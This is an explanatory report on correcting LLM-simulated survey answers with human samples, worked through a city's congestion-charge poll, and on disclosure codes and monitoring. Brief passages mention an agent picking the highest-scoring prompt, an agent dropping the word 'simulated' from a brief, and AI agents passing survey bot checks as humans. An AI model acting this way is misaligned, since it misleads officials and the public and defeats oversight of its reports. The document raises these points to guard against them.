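A city that runs all these checks may end up with a simulation it can't trust and a few hundred answers from real renters. It can still use the simulation by measuring the model's errors on the renters who answered and subtracting those errors from the other simulated answers. Under a few assumptions, the resulting estimate is right on average, however biased the model is, and can be a little more precise than an estimate from the human answers alone.

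### When model answers could stand in for human ones

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give two conditions under which researchers could skip this correction. They treat the model as a black box, so the conditions apply to any model.

The first condition is that there is no *training leakage*, meaning the model's score on the test questions must not come from having read them in training. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction only reduced this to 330. GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have done slightly better.

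Researchers can meet this condition by testing a model with public weights on surveys from after its release, or by drawing the test questions at random from a complete list. In a random draw, the chosen questions are as likely as the others to be in the model's training data, so its score is a fair estimate for the whole list. The city could draw from every transport poll of the past 20 years, but the $9 charge wouldn't be on that list. Hullman and colleagues add that the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, usually come without a record of their training data.

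The second condition is that the model's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. For an overall share, the errors must average zero. For a gap between two groups, the average error must be the same in both. A very accurate model can fail this condition. Suppose again that support for the charge is 50% among car owners, who are half the renters, and 74% among the others. A model predicts 95% of renters in each group correctly, but its mistakes are all false yeses for car owners and all false noes for the others. Its answers put support at 55% and 69%. The overall share is still 62%, but the gap shrinks from 24 points to 14.

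Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, studied this problem in text analysis, where models sort documents into categories in place of human readers. In one simulation, 90% of the model's labels were correct, but when the labels were used directly in a regression, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias at roughly 30%. A report could therefore state the 90% accuracy truthfully and still give an interval that probably misses the true value.

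### Why the second condition needs human data

An error is the difference between a simulated answer and a human one, so researchers who have no human answers can't see whether the errors cancel. Ludwig and colleagues reject several ways around this problem. Researchers could claim that the model makes no errors, which is hard to defend for any current model. They could also assume that errors are independent across prompts or models, and use the disagreements to estimate the size of the errors. But different models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many mistakes.

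Researchers could also define the model's output as what they are studying. The estimate is then correct by definition, but the council wants to know what renters think. Researchers would also still have to decide which model to believe. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label news headlines as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts each, and then related the labels to the company's share returns. The estimated relationship changed in size and even direction depending on the model and prompt.

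### Correcting the 62%

Statistical calibration replaces these assumptions with a sample of human answers. Its best-known form is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. For the congestion charge, it would work as follows.

1. Question a random sample of renters, and record the traits that the personas use.
2. Have the model answer as each of these renters, from the traits alone.
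3. Have the same model, with the same prompt, answer for a much larger set of profiles from the same population.
4. Compare the two answers for each renter in the sample, and use the differences to correct the large simulated set.

For an average or a share, the estimate is

corrected share = human share + λ × (simulated share in the large set − simulated share for the people questioned)

The model's bias is in both simulated shares, so the subtraction removes it. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the simulation counts. At 0, the estimate uses only the human answers, and at 1 it applies the full correction. If *n* people answered and the large set contains *N* simulated answers,

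variance = λ² × (variance of simulated answers) / *N* + (variance of [human answer − λ × simulated answer]) / *n*

and the standard error is its square root.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated renters favour the charge, and the city also surveys 400 real renters. The model also simulates an answer for each of those 400.

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter says yes | 176 | 24 | 200 |
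| Renter says no | 64 | 136 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Real support is 50% in this sample, and the model puts it at 60% for the same people. The two disagree in 88 cases, or 22%. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 50 + (62 − 60) = 52%. The differences between human and simulated answers have a variance of 0.22 − 0.10² = 0.21, so the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + 0.21 / 400) = 2.3 points

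compared with √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 points for the people alone. The city would have needed about 455 people to reach 2.3 points without the model, so the 10,000 simulated answers are worth about 55 extra people.

The city can do better by choosing the λ that makes the variance smallest:

best λ = (covariance of human and simulated answers) / (variance of simulated answers × (1 + *n*/*N*))

Here the covariance is 176/400 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.14, so the best λ is 0.14 / (0.24 × 1.04) = 0.56.

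| Estimate | Support | 95% interval | Precision equals a sample of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone, uncorrected | 62% | 61% to 63% | (10,000, if the model were unbiased) |
| People alone | 50% | 45% to 55% | 400 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 52% | 47% to 57% | about 455 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.56 | 51% | 47% to 55% | about 580 |

The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, and it doesn't overlap any of the other three. Those three all include 50%, so the city can't tell the council that most renters back the charge.

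The full correction (λ = 1) can also make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. This would happen if the model disagreed with 26% of the people instead of 22%, with the same overall shares. A well-chosen λ prevents this by giving a poor simulation little weight.

The large simulated set adds only the 2-point difference between 62% and 60% to the estimate. This corrects for the 400 including, by chance, slightly fewer renters of the kind the model predicts will favour the charge. Pollsters make a similar correction when they weight a sample to match the census. If the personas contain only census traits, ordinary weighting might provide much of the same gain without a language model, so the city should compare the two methods before paying for the simulation.

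### Unequal samples and differences between groups

Egami and colleagues propose *design-based supervised learning*, which starts from the simulated average and subtracts the model's average error. When everyone is equally likely to be questioned, this gives the same result as λ = 1. The method also allows for unequal chances of selection, provided the researchers know them. If the city contacts renters in a small outlying district at four times the usual rate, to get enough answers there, each error from that district counts a quarter as much. Everyone in the target population must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for people the city could never have asked.

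The same correction works for relationships between variables. Ludwig and colleagues run one regression on the model's answers and another on its errors, then subtract the second result from the first. In the car-ownership example, the simulated gap is 14 points. The model's average error is −5 points for renters without a car and +5 for car owners, a difference of −10, so the corrected gap is 14 − (−10) = 24 points.

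They tested this on bills that trained people had already sorted by topic. Each of 1,000 trials used 5,000 bills with model labels and only 250 with human labels. Most uncorrected estimates were badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and they were more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The results were similar with 125 human labels. But a bill's topic is much easier to predict than a stranger's opinion of a road charge, so the city shouldn't expect the same gain in precision.

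Correction also limits the damage from analytic flexibility. Two pipelines with different prompts may report 44% and 62%, but after correction both figures estimate the same share of real renters. An agent could still try many prompts and report the highest corrected figure, but this would change the result much less.

### Experiments with both kinds of subject

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use prediction-powered inference to plan studies. They treat human subjects as the gold standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations". Their framework estimates how many human subjects alone would give the same precision as a combined study, and how to divide a budget between human and simulated subjects.

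In an experiment, researchers apply the correction to each group separately. Suppose the city assigns 200 real renters to read the sentence about buses and 200 to a control group, and support differs by 5 points between the groups. The model's answers differ by 11 points for the same people and by 12 in the large simulated experiment. With λ = 1, the corrected effect is 5 + (12 − 11) = 6 points. On average, this also removes the bias from user drift, because the model drifts the same way when it answers for the real participants.

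van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive estimators for such experiments that are unbiased even in small samples. Some of them have the model answer both versions for every simulated person. A persona that favours the charge without the sentence will usually favour it with the sentence as well, so the difference between its two answers varies less than the difference between two unrelated personas. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, also use model predictions to sharpen the analysis of an experiment on real subjects.

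Adding simulated answers can't make up for an experiment that is far too small. With 200 renters in each group, the standard error of the effect is about 5 points. If the simulation added the equivalent of 14% more people, the standard error would fall to 4.7 points, and the city still couldn't tell an effect of 6 points from zero.

### Gains so far

That 14% is close to the best gain researchers have reported for simulated people. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulations of two large social surveys, and gained up to 14%.

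The gain depends on how strongly the human and simulated answers correlate across individuals. For an average with the best λ,

equivalent number of people = *n* / (1 − *r*² × *N* / (*N* + *n*))

where *r* is that correlation. For the city's 400 renters and 10,000 simulated answers, the formula gives the following.

| Correlation between a person's answer and the model's | Equivalent number of people |
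|---|---|
| 0.2 | 416 |
| 0.35 | 453 |
| 0.5 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,809 |

The correlation of 0.57 in the worked example looks optimistic, because by this formula the gain in the study of moral dilemmas corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. More simulated answers wouldn't help much. In the worked example, raising their number from 10,000 to a million adds the equivalent of about ten people.

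Software examples can make the gains look larger. In an example from van Loon and Kanopka's *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), the standard error falls from 0.133 to 0.096, a gain that would otherwise take nearly twice as many people. But the data are invented, and the code creates each "prediction" by adding noise to the person's true answer, so predictions and answers correlate at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. Even with predictions this good, the package's recommended design spends $4,850 of a $5,000 budget on people.

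Better models should raise the gains, but only up to a point, because people's views on one issue often don't follow from their views on another. People also don't always repeat their own answers two weeks later, as the study by Park and colleagues found. The statistical methods are improving too, and newer versions of prediction-powered inference give more precise estimates from the same data than the original did.

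### When it is worth the trouble

The package's example assumes $5 for a human answer and one cent for a prediction. At those prices, 10,400 simulated answers cost $104. A 14% gain on 400 people is equivalent to 56 more interviews, which would cost $280, so the city saves $176 before paying for the analysis. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure the model's errors would be just as happy with the human data alone. For a single survey of renters, they probably would be.

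Calibration makes more sense when each human answer is expensive or the study is large. With 10,000 participants at $5 each, a 13% gain is worth more than $6,000. Calibration can also help studies that compare many messages or look for small differences between groups, where researchers can seldom afford enough people. Researchers can first estimate the correlation cheaply with a pilot of 100 people. Van Loon and Kanopka suggest that the gain is modest when the correlation is above 0.3, substantial above 0.5 and large above 0.7.

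The method's guarantees also require that the people questioned represent the population the council cares about, and that the large simulated set describe that same population. If the city recruits its 400 people from an online panel where support for the charge is 8 points higher than among renters in general, the correction will pull the simulated answers towards the panel's and make the estimate about 8 points too high. The standard error of 2.3 points will not reflect this bias. Researchers can reweight an unrepresentative sample, but only for differences they have measured.

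The model must also produce its answers without using the human ones. If an agent tunes its prompt to the 400 real answers, the measured error will be too small, and the correction will leave some of the bias in the larger set. Choosing λ on the same human answers used for the correction can also bias the estimate, so van Loon and Kanopka recommend estimating λ on one half of the sample, applying it to the other half, and swapping the halves.

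Even when all these conditions are met, calibration gives the right answer only on average. A single sample of 400 can be unrepresentative by chance, and with fewer people the estimate of the model's error is less reliable. For a group that makes up 5% of renters, the sample contains about 20 people, and a 14% gain in effective sample size makes their answers about as informative as those of 23 people without the simulated answers.

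Calibration requires human answers to compare with the model's. Some researchers hope to simulate groups that rarely answer surveys, people in the past, or the public's reaction to a policy that doesn't exist yet. In these cases there are no human answers, so the model's error is unknown. The city can correct its simulation by asking today's renters what they think of the proposed charge, but it can't yet find out how they will feel after paying it for five years. If it applies today's correction to that later question, it assumes that the model's error will stay the same, which it can't check until the five years have passed.

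## Disclosure and monitoring from the pipeline to the decision

After these checks, the city has three figures for the same question. Support is 62% among the simulated renters, 50% among the 400 real ones, and 51% in the corrected estimate. All three look like poll results in a council paper, so anyone who copies one into another document should also state where it came from and what conclusions it can justify.

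### What to attach at each hand-off

When the pipeline saves the answers as a dataset, it should record the origin of every row and the versions of the model and prompt. One origin label per row isn't enough when a row mixes real and synthetic data, as in Pew's digital twins, where the age and voting record came from a real person and the answers came from a model. The UK's Market Research Society (MRS) says in its *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) that where a dataset combines real and synthetic data, "each synthetic data element would need to be clearly identifiable". This can mean marking whole columns, or single cells if a model has filled in a question that somebody skipped.

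The analysis code should then count the human and simulated rows behind every percentage and print both numbers next to it. For the online sample that Public Sentiment Institute boosted with AI agents, it would print "373 people, 114 simulated". The code should also stop with an error if any row has no recorded origin, so that somebody notices the problem and has to fix it before the report can go out.

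The label marking answers as simulated belongs in the report's headline finding and in the title of every table and chart, because people copy those without the method section. "62% of simulated renters back the charge" becomes false if someone drops the word "simulated". "A language model predicted that 62% of renters would back the charge" is harder to make false by accident. In its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reserves "poll", "survey" and similar terms for data that come mainly from human respondents.

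The headline should also say that no real people answered. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, require disclosing the number of real respondents. They advise against reporting the number of AI agents, because it depends on technical details such as retries and reveals little about data quality. In a headline, "1,000 simulated renters" would look like a sample size, so that figure belongs in the technical notes. The task force's model statement for a simulated sample includes "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses."

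Reporters often work from press releases, so the release should contain a sentence they can use unchanged, such as "A computer simulation, in which no renters took part, put support for the charge at 62%." An official who finds the figure in a news story should look up the original record, and leave the figure out if there isn't one. The council minutes should list the records behind the figures councillors saw. If a figure later turns out to be wrong, that list is the quickest way to find the votes it may have affected.

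### A one-page record for the congestion charge

This is what the invented record might contain after the city has surveyed 400 renters and run the robustness audit.

| Entry | Congestion-charge record, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Figure | A language model predicted that 62% of renters would back a $9 weekday charge |
| Real people behind the figure | None |
| Model | Model A, exact version and settings, with the dates of all runs |
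| Prompt | Version 12, which mentions the buses before the price; the trace holds the eleven earlier versions |
| Personas | 1,000, built from census tables by age, income, district and car ownership |
| Human check | Failed. Among 400 randomly chosen renters, 50% were in favour. The model predicted 60% for the same people, so it was 10 points too high (give or take 4.5), and the city's limit was 5 |
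| Robustness audit | Implementation-sensitive. Simulated support ranged from 41% to 71% and exceeded half in 8 of 12 set-ups |
| Corrected estimate | 51% (47% to 55%), assuming that the 400 represent the city's renters and that nobody tuned the prompt to their answers |
| Claim permitted | "About half of renters support the charge. The survey cannot show whether a majority does." |
| Claim ruled out | "Most renters back the charge" |
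| Responsible | The analyst who ran the pipeline; the head of research, who approved the claim |
| Used in | Transport report, press release, council brief |
| Check again | If the price or the exemptions change, if the model changes, or after 12 months |

Before the survey, the permitted claim in version 1 could only have been a hypothesis, such as "Renters may favour the charge, so a survey is worth paying for". Software can copy most of the entries from the trace, but a person should write and sign the permitted claim. The record has to list the assumptions behind the 51% because, as Hullman and colleagues stress, statistical calibration preserves validity only under explicit assumptions.

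### How this compares with other proposals

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* proposes a six-item disclosure checklist meant to expose the failure in the trace rather than in the final score. The abstract doesn't list the items, but the paper calls for researchers to state and test their assumptions, and those would belong in the city's record. One is that the model's answers don't depend on whether the prompt is a paragraph or a list. In the robustness audit, changing the format shifted simulated support by up to 8 points.

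Rothschild and colleagues divide disclosure into two tiers. The required tier covers what the AI did, whether and how people checked it, and how many humans responded. The enhanced tier adds information such as the model's version, settings, memory, known biases, prompts and code. The task force deliberately prescribes no validation method, so a researcher could meet the required tier by disclosing that nobody had checked the answers. The city's record is stricter because a missing check limits what the brief may claim.

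The task force also generally exempts AI that drafts questions or writes up results, reasoning that readers can inspect the questionnaire or report themselves. Readers can spot a badly worded question this way, but if a pipeline drops the word "simulated" when it shortens its own report into a brief, they can't tell from the brief that the word was removed. The simulated respondents would still have to be disclosed, but an agent that writes the brief can leave out that disclosure too.

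*What People Almost Did* (2026) asks researchers to state what type of claim they are making and to match the evidence to it. A good fit with behaviour is enough to support a prediction that renters will vote no, but a claim that they will do so because they distrust the city needs evidence about their reasons. The paper recommends storing each scenario with the agent's reasoning and action, so that the people concerned, in this case real renters, can read the record and dispute it. *ODD+LLM* (2026) proposes a way to specify agents' behaviour so that others can reproduce a simulation. That would help with the audit, though a reproducible simulation can still be wrong about renters.

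These proposals mostly apply once somebody has decided to simulate. "Fake Plastic Voters", a preprint by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his team, helps political parties decide whether to simulate at all. Under its rules, as Novelli explained them to Karpas, a party that wants to know how people make sense of politics should talk to real voters, because a simulation misses the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. To test a message or a position, a party may consider a simulated focus group, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Using one for internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but a party shouldn't use one to decide whether to enter an alliance.

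Novelli ranks simulated people by how closely they resemble real ones, from personas invented by an ordinary chatbot to digital twins of real individuals. He prefers a simulated population that statistically matches the real one, which falls between the two, because twins require a lot of computation and raise legal problems.

Under these rules, the city could use simulated renters to narrow its twelve messages, but not to decide on the charge. The rules' weak point is the test of resemblance, because a party can't tell how closely simulated voters resemble real ones on an issue until it has asked some real voters about it. The city's personas match the census, which puts them in the range Novelli prefers, but support among them was still 12 points higher than among the 400 real renters.

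### Which rules bind whom

Professional bodies have written most of the rules that mention simulated respondents. Besides AAPOR and MRS, these bodies include ESOMAR, an international research association that has revised its joint code with the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). The US Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) reached its current form in September. More than 400 agencies are also certified to an international standard, ISO 20252. Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* describes the standard's 2026 update.

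| Rules | Whom they bind | Operative duty | Simulated respondents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | Members | "Poll" and "survey" "should not be used to describe data created through artificial intelligence" | Yes, by name |
| ICC/ESOMAR | ESOMAR members, and members of associations that adopt the code | The client "must be informed when AI or other emerging technologies are to be used" | Yes, as "synthetic personas" |
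| MRS | Members and partner companies | They "must record and communicate to clients" which outputs are AI-generated | Yes, as synthetic data |
| Insights Association | Members | AI-generated data "must be clearly distinguished from data directly derived from research subjects" | Yes, by name |
| ISO 20252:2026 | Certified agencies | Policies and monitoring for AI and automation | Presumably, as a use of AI |

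The codes differ in whom they protect. The MRS code mainly concerns what the client learns. The ICC/ESOMAR code also requires researchers and clients to disclose, when they publish results, whether AI or synthetic data "played a significant role". The AAPOR code is the strictest about what the public sees. AAPOR members must state whether a sample was AI-generated, explain how it was generated, and make a reasonable effort to put this information where readers can find it without following several links.

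None of this binds the city or the newspaper that reports its figures. Enforcement against members is also fairly weak. The Insights Association's sanctions range from a private written warning to public expulsion, and its deliberations are confidential. But the professional bodies can respond quickly. AAPOR's task force published its proposals in May 2026, and members had adopted the required disclosures by June. AAPOR (2026) has also stopped reviewing its code on a fixed five-year cycle.

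Rothschild and colleagues urge journals to make the enhanced disclosures a condition of publication. Ethics boards exist to protect human subjects, so they may never review a simulation built only from census tables. A digital twin raises more questions because it uses a real person's answers. According to the Insights Association's *Code in Action*, participants may not expect their data to be used to simulate respondents, and consent forms should cover such uses.

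The EU's AI Act offers limited help here. Article 50 requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty depends on who wrote the text, so it wouldn't apply to a journalist who writes her own story about the 62%, whatever the source of that figure. The article also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, but the mark would be lost when the answers are turned into a percentage.

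Government standards for statistics leave a similar gap. US federal survey standards apply to federal agencies, not to cities. Under the Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on analysis, quality assurance should be proportionate to the risk. This principle reasonably covers a simulation, but the guidance doesn't specify how officials should label the result.

The city can fill much of this gap with a contract. ICC/ESOMAR encourages the parties to include a clause committing them to its code. The contract could also require an origin column, stored prompts, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the city's approval of any published wording. The contract should give the city the right to commission independent checks, which the code already grants to clients on request.

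### Monitoring after publication

A record that is correct in March can be out of date by October, and people will cite some figures without looking at the record. The city therefore needs to keep checking and to put someone in charge of each check.

| Measure | Person responsible | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of cited figures | City auditor, or anyone outside the research team | Every quarter, and before a close vote |
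| New survey of real renters | Head of research | A new model, a changed proposal, or 12 months |
| Proof that survey-takers are human | Survey manager | Every survey used to check or correct a simulation |
| Incident log | Head of research | Any missing or wrong origin, including those caught before publication |
| Withdrawal | The official who approved the claim | A failed audit, a failed check or a fault in the data |

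The auditor should draw figures at random from council papers and follow each one back to the people who answered. Starting from the pipeline's files would be easier, but it would miss any figure that reached a brief through a news story. If the trail ends before any respondents, the figure fails. The chance of finding at least one misleading figure in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − share of misleading figures)ⁿ

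If 5% of the figures are misleading, an audit of 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and an audit of 45 has a 90% chance. Even if an audit of 45 finds none, up to about 6% of the figures could still be misleading.

Rothschild and colleagues suggest that AI could help with such audits by comparing reports with the data behind them. But they warn against relying solely on language models to evaluate the work of language models.

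Repeat surveys show whether a simulation keeps up with changes in opinion. In 2026, the research company Strat7 repeated an earlier comparison, using a representative sample of 3,000 people and data from two synthetic data companies. It compared the real change since 2025 with the change implied by the synthetic data (Research Live, *Synthetic data survey responses ‘significantly different’ to humans, finds study*, 2026). One of the two companies was new in 2026, which makes it harder to tell whether synthetic data improved in general. A city that wants to track its own vendor should keep the questions the same and record every model change. With 400 renters in each survey, the margin of error on a change in support is about 7 points, so small shifts will go unnoticed.

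Proving that the 400 renters are human has become harder. *Who Answered This Survey?* reports that the AI agent Sean Westwood built passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. The essay distinguishes deception, where no real person is present, from delegation, where a real person lets an agent fill in the form. Rothschild and colleagues want panel companies to disclose how they verify identities, such as through device checks or an outside service. These checks help with deception, but a renter who delegates will pass all of them. The essay suggests using shorter questions or fifteen-second voice replies to make answering honestly less work.

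AI-written answers can do more harm in a human sample used to check a simulation than in an ordinary survey. If agents fill in a fifth of the forms and answer yes 62% of the time, while people answer yes 50% of the time, measured support rises by 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 points. This error moves the sample's result towards the simulation's, so the simulation looks more accurate than it is.

The incident log should include near misses, such as when the word "simulated" was dropped from a brief but restored before printing. Several near misses at the same hand-off show where to change the template. The log should also record any model change a vendor makes without notice.

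When the city withdraws a finding, the official in charge marks the record as withdrawn, writes to the owner of every document on the "used in" list, and tells the council before any pending vote. If the vote has already happened, the council needs a written note so it can decide whether to reopen the matter. For public errors, AAPOR requires its members to publish the correction in a forum "as similar as possible" to the original. Members must also correct distortions by their clients and make a good-faith effort to reach everyone who received the wrong information.

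Surveys of real people need the same procedure. Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026) discusses how bots and dishonest respondents compromise online panels, and reports that YouGov fully retracted a finding about churchgoing among Generation Z. A retraction on the pollster's website doesn't by itself reach everyone who has cited the finding.

### Would this have stopped the maternal health poll?

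In the Aaru case, readers could find the origin of the numbers by following the links, but the first Axios story didn't mention it. An origin column would have changed nothing, because the public saw only percentages. A general duty to disclose might not have helped either, because Heartland Forward could argue that the note near the end of its release satisfied a rule like the one in the ICC/ESOMAR code. However, that code also requires information in a form the public can easily understand, and a note about "surveying" adults is harder to reconcile with that requirement.

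AAPOR's rules fit the case much better. The ban on "poll" would have required a different title for the sheet, and the rule on accessible disclosure would have required moving the note up. But AAPOR's members adopted the current wording in June, three months after the sheet appeared, and it binds only them.

Disclosing the number of real people asked would probably have made the most difference. A reporter who reads "People asked: none" at the top of a sheet can hardly write that a majority of people trust their doctors. Labelling the firm isn't enough, since Axios did that in its correction but left the claim unchanged.

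Advice to journalists would have been less reliable. After the invented election polls in August, AAPOR urged journalists to use caution, "especially when results are novel or unexpected", but Aaru's results were neither novel nor unexpected. A rule that applies to every figure would have worked better. A list of uses could also have helped Heartland Forward find the uncorrected Arkansas story in minutes.

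### Cost, secrecy and labels nobody reads

The record takes little work. Rothschild and colleagues expect a few sentences to satisfy the required tier, and they are building an online form that should take minutes for researchers who have kept notes. An audit of 45 figures, at an hour each, takes one person a little over a week every quarter. Surveying real renters is the main expense. If each answer costs $5, surveying 400 people costs $2,000, and a carefully drawn random sample costs considerably more. A city that can't pay for a survey can still use its simulation, but given its record, it could present the results only as a hypothesis.

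Vendors may object that their prompts and models are trade secrets, and the codes partly accept this. The Insights Association lets researchers withhold technical details about published findings under "legitimate proprietary or contractual restrictions", and AAPOR's task force accepts a general description when researchers can't share the exact prompt. But a vendor can disclose that no people answered, and how far off its last ten predictions were, without revealing trade secrets. An independent auditor can inspect the prompts under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses that too, the city can't run a full robustness audit, so the permitted claim should be weaker.

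The objection that nobody reads labels is harder to answer. The closest evidence in the studies discussed so far is a headline experiment that Hoq and Weninger analysed, in which a label with an AI system's verdict explained only 0.3% of the variation in people's accuracy ratings. Readers may treat "no renters took part" differently, because it is a fact about how somebody produced a number rather than an opinion about a headline. Still, the city shouldn't rely on labels alone. A template for council papers can block any percentage that lacks a record number, which works even if no councillor opens the record.

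The city can also test its label on its own staff. It could give 100 officials a brief with the disclosure in a footnote and another 100 a brief with "no renters took part" in the headline, then ask all of them how many renters had answered and whether they would write "most renters back the charge" in a paper of their own. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be up to 14 percentage points, so the test could miss a modest improvement, but a label that helps only modestly isn't much protection.
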